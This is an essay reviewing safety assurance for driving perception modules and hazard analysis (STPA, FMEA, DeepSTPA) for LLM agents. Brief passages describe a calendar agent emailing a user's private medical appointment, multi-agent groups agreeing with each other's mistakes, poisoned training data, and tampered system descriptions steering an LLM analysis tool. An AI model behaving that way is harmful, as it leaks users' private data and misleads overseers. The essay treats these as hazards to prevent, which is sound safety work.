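The tracker is harder to analyze. It keeps tracking an object through a short gap in detections and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses, so the exact set of dangerous detection sequences is difficult to write down. But the tracker can only remove misses, not add them, so 19 lost steps in the tracker require at least 19 missed frames in the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use this simpler condition as the limit. It covers every dangerous sequence, along with many harmless ones.

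Engineers cannot reason backward past the detector, because nobody can state which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle in 19 frames. They have to test it. They divide the expected conditions into groups, by weather, type of vehicle and so on, and estimate how often the detector produces the hazardous pattern in each. They multiply each estimate by how often the car meets those conditions. If a car met such an approach once every 100 km, and the detector crossed the limit in one approach in 10,000, this group would contribute at most one crash per million kilometres. Engineers add up the groups and compare the total with the acceptance criterion, reserving part of the criterion for scenarios they have overlooked. The size of that part cannot be derived, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest estimating it from published catalogues of scenarios.

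This method could have exposed the flaw in Uber's software, but only if the engineer's model of the prediction module contained the relevant detail. An engineer working backwards from a failure to brake would have had to ask which inputs make the module place a pedestrian outside the car's path. One such input is a label that changes every second or so, and the module was conventional enough in this respect for an engineer to model its rule. But the models in MoSAFE are simplifications. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, for example, reduce a tracker to its rule for dropping objects. An engineer who simplified Uber's prediction module by leaving out the reset of position history would have derived a limit that missed the danger.

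### Why an average error rate is not enough

As an illustration with an invented error rate, suppose a detector misses the stopped vehicle in 5% of steps on average. If the misses are independent, the expected number in 150 steps is 7.5, and the probability of 19 or more is about 2 in 10,000.

Now suppose the same detector errs in two-second bursts, perhaps because a patch of glare lasts that long. To keep the average at 5%, a burst must occur about once every 40 seconds. A 15-second approach then has about a 3 in 10 chance of containing at least 19 missed steps. The chance of crossing the limit is more than a thousand times higher, even though the average is the same.

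A two-second burst of errors crosses the limit, but it causes a crash only if it comes at nearly the worst moment. If the tracker can bridge nine missed frames, it will hide almost every isolated miss but only the beginning of a long run.

In a driving system, a detector's misses are unlikely to be independent between frames, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. Whatever made the detector miss a vehicle in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A test on unrelated photographs cannot show whether misses persist across frames, and a test on video won't show it either if engineers report only the average miss rate.

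### Testing the derived limit in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their model against WISE-ADS, a complete driving system, in a detailed simulator. Earlier track tests had shown that the simulated braking closely resembled the real car's. They adjusted the model to this system, including its reaction delays, and calculated that the car could safely lose track of the obstacle for 7 frames. The tracker could compensate for another 9 missed frames, so the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe.

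They then suppressed the detections for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, 100 times for each number, at the worst moment according to the model. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model therefore overestimated the danger, mainly because the real software accelerated less during an interruption than the model assumed.

This is good evidence for the model, though only for one scenario and one car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled five other situations, including a slower vehicle merging ahead and a failure to yield at a stop sign, but reported no similar check for any of them. They left steering errors to future work. Even after 100 runs without a collision, the collision rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

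They also propose using the measured figure as the limit, which would let the detector miss the obstacle in up to 23 of any 56 consecutive frames. This is less wasteful than a limit of 16, but the derivation guarantees safety only up to 16 misses. For 17 to 23 misses, the argument depends on the simulator and on the claim that scattered misses are no worse than consecutive ones.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima used the model to decide where to search for failures in the simulator. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, and they estimate that random error sequences would have required orders of magnitude more. Engineers could also search in the simulator alone, which has the advantage of testing the software as written.

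### When two inputs are wrong at once

A planner also uses an estimate of the car's own speed, which can be wrong while the tracker is losing the obstacle. The speed error has a much smaller effect. Because the required braking depends on the square of the speed, underestimating the speed by 7% makes the car brake about 14% too weakly. In the example, however, the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps recalculating and correcting the braking. Even braking at half the required level throughout would overshoot by less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap.

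Weak braking leaves less room for an interruption in detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore recalculate the limit on missed detections assuming the largest speed error they will tolerate. If engineers instead set each limit assuming the other input was perfect, two modules could both be within their limits and still cause a crash together.

They arrange the possibilities in a fault tree whose entries are patterns over time, and show that the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of the probabilities that each input crosses its own limit. This assumes the two errors are independent, which is plausible for a wheel sensor and an object detector. Where safety depends on a camera and a lidar not both missing the same object, engineers have to measure the joint pattern of misses directly, because models can share errors.

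### Limits depend on the rest of the system

Such limits suit an industry in which carmakers buy modules from suppliers. ISO 21448 allows a supplier to develop a component separately, based on documented assumptions about the system it will join and the rate of insufficiencies that system can tolerate. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this approach to a vehicle path planner. The supplier gives the carmaker these assumptions as conditions for integrating the component.

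The result in the braking example depends heavily on those assumptions. In the equation above, the shortest dangerous interruption grows with the square root of the gap the car leaves when it stops. Doubling the gap to 10 metres would raise it from 1.97 to 2.79 seconds, so leaving a larger gap is one way to compensate for a weaker detector. Reducing the gap to 2 metres would lower it to 1.25 seconds.

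An update might make this reduction so that the car blocks less of a junction. The new planner still stops safely with a perfect detector, and the old planner is safe with a detector that sometimes loses an obstacle for 1.5 seconds. But the new planner combined with the imperfect detector can cause a low-speed collision. This is an interaction failure by the four-configuration test, and testing the unchanged detector against its old limit would not reveal it. Engineers would have to derive the detector's limit again after every change to a downstream module. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that upstream changes create the same need, because a change to prediction disrupted an older rule.

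### Must engineers know what triggers an error?

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the triggering conditions behind each hazardous error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that for neural networks this "may neither be feasible nor necessary to assure safety". A detector might miss a vehicle because of noise or a combination of background features that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers would need two images that differ only in the suspected condition, which they often cannot make. They can instead measure how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each group of conditions, which gives statistical assurance without identifying the cause.

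The explanation is still useful because very different conditions can produce the same wrong output, and each may need a different remedy (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). For example, a detector might miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a misleading patch on it, or because its training data didn't include that design of sign.

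The two positions are largely compatible, because estimating a risk and reducing it are different tasks. But a purely statistical assurance holds only while conditions stay the same. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are absent from many datasets and which a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. An error rate measured before scooters arrived is weak evidence of the rate afterwards, and engineers who do not know what triggers the errors will find it harder to predict which changes matter. I would therefore treat known triggering conditions as valuable evidence, but not require them for every error.

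### What the AI standard adds

Once engineers have a limit for a learned module, they need to show that the module meets it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses this task. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Separate parts of it cover restricting insufficient outputs, choosing metrics and thresholds, managing datasets, and analysing the safety of the AI system.

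*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the process to a single road-sign detector. Hawkins starts with the number of missed stop signs the vehicle can tolerate per 1,000 miles, and derives three requirements from that number and the car's stopping distance. The detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres on the planned path, must rarely report one that is absent, and must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

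Hawkins then combines these into one target that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure reflects missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The model must meet the target across ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The developers started with about 52,000 images of German roads, removed signs that British roads do not have, and added synthetic images where heavy rain was too rare. People outside the development team built the final test set. The chosen model met the target up to the middle of the artificial haze scale.

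This process connects data to requirements in much more detail than MoSAFE does. Its weak point is the step from missed signs to a requirement on frames. Hawkins recognises that the car has several chances to see each sign, and that the system's architect can specify how many detections the system needs. But the resulting requirement is an average with no limit on consecutive misses. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the requirement by detecting nineteen signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. A limit on consecutive or total misses per sign would prevent this, and engineers could check it with the same test data if they kept the frames in sequence.

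Averages also treat all errors as equally serious. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard training gives each example the same weight, although some mistakes are far more dangerous than others. If a detector confuses an unfamiliar stop sign with another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight or more examples, but this requires an analysis that works back from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector.

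### Components that an earlier analysis ruled out

This kind of analysis helps only if engineers apply it to the right components. Under ISO 26262, they combine severity, exposure and controllability into a safety level from A to D. Low-risk combinations fall below A and are labeled QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at Qualcomm, argues that a QM component can still cause a SOTIF hazard.

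One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, it offers the feature where the driver still needs to steer. The functional-safety analysis rates this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. Because exposure is low, the result is QM, and the analysis also treats the driver as responsible for activating the feature in the right place. The SOTIF analysis uses the same severity and controllability ratings, but low exposure does not exempt the hazard from further study, so engineers must assess the remaining risk.

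The argument is sound but limited. Engineers who use the QM label to decide which components need a SOTIF analysis will miss some hazards. The example does not show how large the risk is, because the Qualcomm engineers assume that it exceeds the acceptance criterion. Expecting the driver to catch the error also seems optimistic when the driver has just been offered automated steering.

The requirements derived for the component again show the problem with averages. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. Another requires the component to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The limit of one false classification makes sense if it refers to separate episodes of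 misclassification, but then the requirement should specify how long an episode may last.

If one team analyses broken parts and another analyses insufficiencies, both can also miss a hazard that arises only when the two combine. Suppose a rover's camera software fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun while the rover's distance sensor is broken. The camera has not malfunctioned, and the broken sensor would have been harmless if the software had recognised the pedestrian. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* puts both kinds of cause into one diagram, a *component fault and deficiency tree*. A deficiency here is an insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it. Engineers connect the trees for individual components into one for the whole system, then use it to find the smallest combinations of causes that lead to a hazard.

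Zeller, of Siemens, applied the method to a small rover with ultrasonic sensors, a camera, a neural network for detecting pedestrians, and a component that merges their results. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The analysis showed where safety measures were missing, but nobody yet had a way to assign probabilities to deficiencies. Zeller also found that engineers sometimes need to separate an insufficiency from its trigger. MoSAFE comes closer to providing the missing probabilities because it turns a deficiency into a pattern that engineers can count in tests. However, Zeller's trees include the hardware faults that the braking example leaves out. Combining the two methods seems feasible, though engineers would still need to test the patterns in each set of conditions.

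### Driving models trained end to end

The method above depends on knowing what each module passes to the next. Some driving systems replace much of the chain from sensor data to planned path with neural networks that developers train together. These systems may still have parts called perception and prediction, but the parts exchange *latent representations*, long lists of numbers that the networks learned to use but that have no agreed meaning for people. Because the interface between these parts contains no list of obstacles, engineers cannot count missed obstacles there.

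Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge this limitation. Their backward reasoning still works for systems that mix neural networks with conventional algorithms, even if developers tune the whole system together. It does not work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks, including recent designs that aim to be modular. Developers can train a decoder to turn some of the latent information into a readable list of objects, but the decoding is incomplete. The planner might brake for a vehicle that is missing from the list, or ignore one that is on it. A limit on the decoder's errors would therefore not limit the errors in the information the planner uses.

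The vehicle-level result still holds for an end-to-end model, because it depends on the brakes, the road and the intended behaviour. If the model interrupts braking for less than 1.97 seconds in total, the car in the example will not hit the obstacle, whatever happens inside the network. Engineers can therefore treat the whole model as one component and measure how often it exceeds that limit.

Testing an end-to-end model against its limit takes more work than testing a detector. To show at 95% confidence that the model violates the limit in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches, engineers need about 30,000 approaches without a violation in each group of conditions. A detector would need as many, but engineers can run it on recorded drives. An end-to-end model's braking changes what its camera records next, so recordings of another driver are a poor substitute, and engineers have to test the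 model in a realistic simulator or on a road. Retraining changes the whole model, which puts all the earlier results in doubt. When the model fails, engineers cannot tell from the limit which part to repair.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers train a system end to end but divide it into modules with interpretable interfaces, so that engineers can inspect what passes between them. The modules would also share information about the quality of their outputs. According to the paper, modular assurance in its current form will probably reach its limits in fully autonomous driving because it does not account for circular reasoning, but it can serve as a basis for extensions. Circularity would be a particular problem for MoSAFE, which follows a chain backwards from the brakes. If two modules each adjust to the other's output, engineers cannot derive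 a limit for either one first.

A readable interface restores module-level limits only if the later modules rely on it alone. Developers could enforce this by cutting every other connection, but they would give up some of the information that makes end-to-end training attractive. They could instead add a conventional emergency brake with its own detector alongside the learned driver, much as Volvo's system could have run alongside Uber's. Engineers could derive limits for this system in the usual way, and the learned driver would then need a weaker guarantee, provided the two do not tend to miss the same obstacles.

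## Worked hazard analyses, from perception modules to tool-using agents

Czarnecki and Kuwajima could calculate limits for a detector because an equation relates missed frames to a collision, but no such equation exists for an agent that reads a calendar and sends emails. Engineers can still examine the agent's design for ways it could cause harm and write a requirement to prevent each one. This takes only a description of the system and people who understand it, so engineers can start before they build anything. Much of this work on AI systems uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem.

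### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in a handbook that later studies of AI systems follow. The Tempe crash is a convenient example, but the steps are much easier to apply after investigators have explained an accident.

Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything that matters to someone with a stake in the system, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The analysts then define hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For Uber's test car, one loss is injury to a pedestrian, and a matching hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the car must keep a safe distance from people. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards.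 None should mention a component, because naming one this early makes other causes easy to overlook.

Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. In Tempe, the planning software controlled the brakes, the operator supervised the software, and Uber's managers supervised the operator. Feedback was missing at two levels. The software did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, and the managers rarely reviewed the video from the cars.

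The third step is to identify which commands could be unsafe control actions. A command can be hazardous because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or holds it too long or too briefly. For example, it is unsafe for the car not to brake hard when a person is about to enter its path, but also unsafe for it to brake hard when the road is clear and another car is close behind. The analysis therefore covers both the crash in Tempe and the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid.

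Finally, analysts construct loss scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not take effect. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four conditions for adequate control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect and observe the process, and an accurate model of it. Uber's planning software lacked an accurate model. It received a false prediction that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path, and responded as its designers intended.

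These steps would lead an analyst to ask why the software might wrongly treat the road as clear, but only someone who knew the code could have answered.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson and Thomas developed STPA for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

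FMEA, by contrast, starts from the failures of individual parts. According to Leveson and Thomas, such methods work if parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops, and if analysts can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results. Software often breaks these assumptions. The lander's sensors behaved as expected and its software met its requirements, so FMEA would have had no failed part to start from.

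A careful FMEA of the lander might well have listed "false landing signal" as a sensor failure and identified early shutdown as its effect. But the analyst would then have estimated how often the sensor fails this way, when in fact unfolding the legs routinely produced the signal.

Another of their examples is harder for FMEA because no component failed. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were parked on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars. An analyst using STPA would have listed "disable the car" as a command and looked for situations in which giving it is hazardous. This approach suits the problem better, but the analyst still has to think of the case where the car is on a ferry.

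### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons, their method, STPA, found every cause that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind tests against real accidents are the right kind of evidence, but the handbook gives no figures for the comparisons and refers readers to talks at workshops on STPA itself.

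Independent figures are less dramatic. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants analysed safety-critical software with STPA, FMEA or fault trees. Average effectiveness was 12% higher with STPA than with FMEA, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021), and 21% higher than with fault trees. But STPA took an average of 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees, which contradicts the claim about cost. Participants found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

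In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analysed a forward collision avoidance system with FMEA and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two methods gave similar results, and neither was clearly better. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the system's functions, but based this preference on lessons from carrying out the two analyses.

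This evidence seems to suggest that STPA has a modest advantage. None of these comparisons involved a language-model agent. For such agents, the advantage might be larger because interactions matter more, or smaller because nobody can fully describe how the controller behaves.

Measuring coverage properly requires a list of hazards that the analysts have not seen, and such lists are rare. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts predicted with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, but notes that such studies are difficult in practice. It also proposes a trial in which one group uses ordinary STPA and another uses an extended version, with the number of unsafe control actions each group identifies as one measure. The trial would be easier to run, but identifying more unsafe control actions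 does not necessarily make an analysis better.

### Extending the analysis into training

An ordinary hazard analysis treats a learned model as a single component that may give a wrong output. Fixing a wrong output often means changing the training data or the model's design, so two related methods extend the analysis to both.

HILLS, a hierarchical version of HAZOP, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned model, and the model's internal layers. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock. At the system level, they combined the guide word "no" with "action" and found that the vehicle could follow an erratic path, because the current pushes the vehicle when the vehicle does nothing.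 One cause they identified was a temporary loss of camera data, and one remedy was a separate acoustic guidance system.

At the development level, they found that wrong labels could lower the network's accuracy and that an attacker could poison its training data. Inside the network, a badly chosen pooling layer, which condenses the image, could discard details the vehicle needs. They added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" because the traditional ones did not cover such cases well.

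Linking the levels is difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level may help explain "no action" at another, but they admit that this works only if different experts choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities connecting causes to threats, but its numbers are purely illustrative. This is a serious gap for finding interaction failures, because the analysts examine each level separately and have no reliable way to combine their findings.

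DeepSTPA makes a similar extension to STPA. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most modelled only the system in operation. Their table lists two that also covered development and none that looked inside a learned model. DeepSTPA therefore adds developers to the control structure and treats choices about training as control actions.

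One example of a DeepSTPA analysis covers an emergency brake whose software is trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards in a simulator. Ordinary STPA would identify the danger that the brake does not receive the right command. The DeepSTPA analysis traced that danger to possible causes such as a reward function that omits a secondary goal, or a layer that extracts too little detail from the input.

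These causes are plausible, but the resulting requirements are weak. They include adding variety to the training data, balancing exploration against known good actions, and replaying past experience during training. A competent developer would probably do all this anyway, and none of it sets a limit on how often the brake may fail. MoSAFE produces such a limit for a detector but doesn't explain what to change in training.

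Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA by rating both methods themselves. They scored STPA's coverage of hazards as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, but acknowledged that DeepSTPA is harder and takes more time. The baseline was an earlier STPA of a simple brake with sensors, a controller and actuators, so it could hardly have included faults in a learned model. The comparison shows that a larger diagram gives analysts more to examine, but it doesn't measure what share of the real hazards they found.

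### Medical systems, image generators and a trail guide

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, one that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and one that generates images for artists planning videos. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering different parts of its development and use, and they concluded that STPA needed only minor changes.

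Their most useful findings concern people. The sepsis model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. If the data team trains it on variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, its warning may come too late to help. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the warnings, the model also becomes a controller of the doctor, which changes who can correct a mistake. For the image generator, they found that the people who built the dataset often got no feedback from those who later trained a model on it.

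Tests of the model alone would miss all of these. However, one researcher carried out the analyses, and co-authors and subject experts reviewed them, so we do not know whether another analyst would have found the same hazards. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. None of the three systems they studied was an agent that chooses its own sequence of tools.

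Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, came closer by analysing a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The chatbot is a simple retrieval system that fetches trail records from an outside database and writes an answer from them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

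One unexpected hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The analysts chose three of the 50 hazards and used them to develop a control structure with user feedback and monitoring. They then examined how data scientists could make mistakes when changing the model or its prompts. A data scientist might trust a new version without checking how it interacts with the trail database, or set up a monitoring dashboard without ensuring that anyone looks at it.

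The 50 hazards are far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some do not fit their definition of a hazard. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing remedy. Treating it as a hazard commits the designers to a dashboard before they have considered other ways to notice faults.

Hong and colleagues did not apply the third step to the chatbot's database requests in their worked example, but doing so could reveal several possible failures. The chatbot could answer from the language model's memory without fetching a record. It could fetch the record of a different trail with a similar name, use a record fetched before a storm closed the trail, or stop after the first page of results and miss the closure notice. In each case, the database and the language model might each pass their own tests.

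### A calendar agent that leaks an appointment

Hong and Kästner later helped to analyse an agent with a much narrower task, resolving scheduling conflicts whenever someone edits a calendar (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*). The agent has three tools: `list_events` reads all events and their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message.

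In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob at noon, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues by email and includes details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool does what its designers intended. The leak requires both `list_events`, which lets the agent read the appointment from the calendar, and `send_email`, which lets it send the details.

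Doshi and colleagues adapt the first step of STPA to find such problems in advance. They identify the stakeholders, here the user and the other people invited to an event, then list what each one values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in learning about a change. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses are important enough to address.

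This leads to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only the essential details of an event, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

A language model may follow such requirements most of the time, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate them into rules that ordinary software can check:

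- *A data-flow rule.* All details of an event are private to its attendees. Anything derived from private information is at least as private as its source, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
- *An ordering rule.* Each call to `update_event` must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee.

The data-flow rule is simple to express with sets. Write V(x) for the people allowed to see a piece of information x. If the agent writes a text t using x and y, then

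V(t) ⊆ V(x) ∩ V(y),

and the agent may send t to a person r only if r is in V(t). Only the user may see the medical appointment, while the user and Bob may both see the work meeting. An email that draws on both events is therefore private to the user, and the software blocks it from going to Bob.

Deciding what the agent used is difficult. Everything a tool returns usually goes into the language model's context, where it can influence all later text. If the software treats the whole context as a source, even a harmless email saying "our meeting is now at 3 p.m." counts as derived from the medical appointment. The data-flow rule then forbids an email that the ordering rule requires, which is a feature interaction between two safety rules. One solution Doshi and colleagues suggest is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the message.

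The translation can also lose part of a requirement. Suppose the user types into the chat that the meeting has to move because of a clinic visit. The privacy requirement covers this message because it gives a personal reason for the change, but the data-flow rule as written may not cover it, since the reason is not a detail of any event. Designers therefore have to check the rules against the original losses as well as check the agent against the rules.

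### Enforcing the rules

Software outside the agent would intercept and check each tool call before it runs. Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers of enforcement, so that developers do not have to choose between blocking everything risky and asking the user about every step.

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies a data flow or sequence of calls | Private data may not go into an email |
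| Mustlist | Requires one | An email to each attendee must follow an update |
| Allowlist | Permits one without asking | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

Developers can set these tiers more or less strictly. A very cautious policy would block `send_email` after any use of `list_events`. This would prevent the leak, but it could stop most legitimate notifications, since the agent normally has to read the calendar to find a conflict. Developers who accept more risk could allow emails that follow approved templates, or require confirmation only for recipients outside the company.

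Confirmation is the weakest tier, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. Each request also has to show the right information. The user in the example approved moving the meeting, but not the text of the email.

The checking software needs information on which data is private and what each tool can do. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling them. MCP has only a few optional annotations for this, and it advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring three labels: a tool's capabilities (such as reading or writing), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label marks data as possibly personal, the software could ask the user.

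These labels would let one rule cover many tools, including those that developers add later. But the rule would depend on the labels being correct. If the calendar tool marks the title of the medical appointment as public, the software will let it through. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust labels on their own tools, but recognise that an open market would need certification or some other way to check them.

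### What the Alloy check covers

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the extended protocol in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. They specified the tools, messages and labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. It still found safe sequences, such as creating an event, moving a meeting and notifying the participants. This matters because an agent that could never send an email would also pass the privacy check.

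Within the limits of the model, this is stronger evidence than a test on sample conversations, because the analyser checks every sequence up to a set length. It does not cover longer sequences. More importantly, the analysis applies to a model of the framework, not a deployed agent. The software to intercept tool calls was still only planned, and a fault in it or a way around it could allow a leak that the analyser had ruled out. The analysis also assumes that the labels are correct, so it cannot detect a wrong one.

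The check cannot reveal a loss that the analysts didn't list. For instance, the agent could follow both rules and still cancel an important meeting. Doshi and colleagues mention rescheduling high-priority meetings as a risk, but neither rule addresses it. Proofs about combined capabilities have the same limitation because they start from a list of forbidden outcomes.

### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

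Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements. They consider narrow agents more feasible to secure and still useful to companies. In some high-stakes settings, they would give agents very little autonomy or not use them at all.

One possible reply is that STPA starts from losses, many of which an analyst can name without knowing the task. A company does not want an agent to leak customer records, whether the agent is booking travel or writing code. An agent with a thousand possible tasks may also have only twenty tools, and analysts can examine the commands it gives to each. Rismani and colleagues expect a map of who does and does not have control to help in examining increasingly agentic systems, though they did not test this.

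The reply works best for prohibitions that apply everywhere, such as never deleting the backups, and less well for duties, because "notify every attendee after an update" makes sense only for particular tasks. Many prohibitions also depend on context. Sending medical details to a colleague is a leak, but sending them to the user's doctor may be exactly what the user asked for. A general-purpose agent would therefore need either very broad blocks or frequent confirmation, and both make it less useful. Designers can narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain for the agent.

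### Systems of several agents

Adding more agents creates hazards that do not appear in an analysis of each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that a single organisation controls. When someone joins a company, for instance, one agent might process the new employee's details while others set up computer access and pay. They describe six ways in which such a group can fail:

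- Errors pass from one agent to the next and grow.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
- Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the overall result is poor.

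This is closer to FMEA than to STPA, because the analyst starts from a list of failures, but most of these failures belong to the group of agents. The list is a useful prompt for analysts, particularly for common-cause failures in which similar models fail together. However, Reid and colleagues leave the organisation using the agents to judge how severe each failure would be. They recommend tests that increase the possible harm in stages, starting with simulations.

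STPA works better when one agent assigns work to specialised agents, because its instructions are commands and their reports are feedback. The control structure is much less clear when several agents discuss a problem as equals. Rismani and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with people, because describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out joint decisions and social influence. Analysts could draw each agent as a controller of all the others, but ten agents would then have 90 control relationships before the analysts listed any commands.

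### Language models as hazard analysts

Analyses of this size are an obvious task for a language model. Hong and colleagues found GPT-4o good at following checklists and suggesting possibilities, but still relied on people to judge severity and decide where to focus. They also warn that developers without safety training may analyze hazards more superficially when a model makes the work easy.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that automates more of the process. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. There are four types, so five controllers with three commands each would give 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 slots. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees completeness only within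 the control structure that the model drafted. If the model leaves out a controller, the code creates no slots for that controller.

The number of unsafe control actions the tool lists depends heavily on the model. When Tetteh and colleagues ran it on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 per system and GPT-4o produced 45. Four of the five models they tried, including Claude Sonnet 4, gave fairly stable counts when rerun with different random seeds, so an engineer who ran one model several times could easily mistake a stable count for a complete list. The larger count may include repeated or trivial cases, and nobody checked either model's list against a known set of hazards.

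They then applied STPA to the tool itself, whose controllers include the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer. They identified hazards such as unrecorded calls to the model, reports issued with unresolved errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. From these they derived eight principles for running such a tool, including keeping a log, recording the exact model version and treating system descriptions as untrusted.

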